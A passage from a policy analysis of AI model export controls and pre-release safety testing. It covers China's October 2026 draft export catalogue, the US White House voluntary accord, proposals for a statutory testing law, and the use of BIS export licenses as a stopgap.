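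The Chinese government is also preparing export controls on AI models. In the summer of 2026 it discussed possible limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, partly because of concern about American models like Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export China bans or restricts. Twenty-three are in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The ministries took public comments on the draft until November 15, but their requirement to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately.

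The draft would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin (2026). Another reported limit is 10^26 training operations, the number BIS used in 4E091. A model with 1.5 trillion parameters, all used for every token, takes 1.8 × 10^26 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, so it would be restricted if exceeding either limit is enough, but not if a model must exceed both.

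Two other entries concern what an AI system does. China would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities, according to the state news agency Xinhua (Xie and Huang, 2026). The ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that the malicious-code technology could help attackers damage critical infrastructure, a concern close to the one behind the June order against Anthropic.

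The spokesperson also explained how the draft would treat different ways of selling a model abroad:

- Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. If a company used its own overseas cloud and the risk was relatively controllable, it could get an automatic license.
- Foreigners could use a restricted model through a programming interface, an app or a website without any export license. Small versions that run on a user's device would be outside the control too.
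- Models that are already open would be outside the control. Future open releases would qualify for automatic licenses, which the spokesperson described as allowing export more or less as soon as the company files.

Beijing has therefore drawn almost the same line between weights and hosted access as BIS did in January 2025. The two differ on open releases, where a Chinese developer would still have to file for an automatic license first. If the government later stopped granting those licenses automatically, it would have a control over publication that BIS lacks.

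A company must register when it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies must report the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the purpose and the expected price. In answers carried by the Chinese news site Phoenix (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said the aims were to learn about demand for these exports, manage them better and guard against risks.

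The announcement doesn't require a safety test for registration, and the ministry's explanation of the draft doesn't mention one for a license either. Officials might need technical evidence to decide whether a model belongs under the entry for finding vulnerabilities, but that evidence would only determine which rule applies, and the model wouldn't have to meet any standard. DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered by October 22, according to an account linked to state television and quoted in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The same account said that AI companies could keep selling abroad "as usual", as Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*.

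China requires safety reviews through a separate domestic system. Graylin and Rosenwasser explain that a company must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering a generative AI service to the public. More than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Because the system also enforces China's rules on content, a completed filing is weak evidence that a model was tested well for dangerous capabilities. Still, China's system shows that a government can require a review before launch without treating the launch as an export.

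The two ministries had apparently not published a final version of the draft by early December. Companies still have to register until they do. The treatment of open models matters most for American policy, because if Beijing approves future releases almost automatically, foreign users will keep getting strong Chinese models that no American evaluator has tested.

### Voluntary commitments

President Trump and the largest American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29, 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

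An auditor could look at some things that an export license would miss, including what a company does with a new model before launch and how it treats American users. The accord also avoids the argument about whether access is an export. But an audit of a company's safety procedures is different from a dangerous-capability evaluation, and an auditor might approve good paperwork without anyone having tried to get the model to help make a pathogen. The timetable is also odd, because minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired auditors.

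The accord is faster than a new law. Because signing is voluntary, nobody is likely to challenge it in court, but the government also can't fine a company merely for breaking its promises. Officials could threaten to send an is-informed letter, as Kessler hinted to Congress in July, but the promises would then depend on the government's weakest legal theory. That theory holds that an AI model is itself an item under export law and that giving someone access to the model exports it. Mayer Brown considers both claims novel.

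### A law that covers releases directly

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants Congress to act, and according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, in June 2026 he endorsed mandatory testing before release, with government power to block unsafe models, much as the Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) goes further, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. It also suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

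A law of this kind would close most of the domestic gaps. It could apply to a model that stayed in the United States and had been used only by American staff, and to a launch limited to Americans. Congress could also cover foreign models offered in the United States. The European Union's AI Act already does something similar. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that it requires adversarial testing for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, with enforcement powers from August 2026. An American developer that sells such a model in Europe has to comply even if the weights never leave the United States.

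A statute would also have a stronger legal basis than the June order, because Congress would have explicitly given the government the power. Developers could still bring First Amendment claims, particularly against tests of the content of a model's output.

The main weakness is how long a testing condition could take to become law. The Remote Access Security Act won a large majority in the House but still has not become law, and Amodei's plan is far more ambitious and has powerful opponents. David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Amodei has a commercial interest in the rules, though his proposal would also restrict Anthropic. The Democrats won control of Congress in November, but that doesn't guarantee a bill Trump would sign.

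Export controls could still support such a law without requiring any tests themselves. According to Rhodium Group, if AI that improves itself is dangerous enough to justify slowing American developers, the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too. Tighter chip controls would give American developers more time for tests, whichever law required them.

### Export control as a stopgap

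While Congress debates, BIS could add the weights of the most advanced closed models to its control list after notifying two committees, and offer a license exception to developers that pass a published test. Its authority over developers is strongest when they copy weights abroad. Only a few companies would have to comply at first, and all of them have reasons to host models in other countries.

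The benefits could extend beyond the exported copies. Developers usually prefer to maintain one version of a model, so a safeguard fixed for foreign customers would probably protect Americans too. If the test found something alarming, officials could ask the company to delay or withdraw the model at home. The competitive disadvantage also looks modest. The best open models were four to seven months behind in July, so a 21-day test would use up between a tenth and a sixth of that lead, and less if the developer started it before training had finished.

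There is a good case for a testing condition if the only alternative for the next year is voluntary audits. BIS could limit the damage to allies by publishing the standard, using foreign evaluators and exempting existing services. It could also have the rule expire when Congress passes something better, or after two years if Congress does nothing.

Opponents can answer that a temporary system might remove the pressure for a better one, since officials who can already get tests through export licenses have less reason to ask Congress for a law with proper standards and court review. Officials would also keep a great deal of discretion, and BIS's recent record raises doubts about how they would use it. Rhodium Group recounts reports that Commerce paused its investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general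 counsel contacted BIS. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23, after the case had become a public scandal. An agency that yields to such pressure might also be lenient about a favored developer's test results.

Better procedures could fix much of this, but not the problem of internal use. If the greatest danger comes from models that help build stronger models, the test has to happen before the developer's own staff start relying on them. BIS can't require that through an export license, however strict, because American engineers working in the United States don't need a license to use the model.
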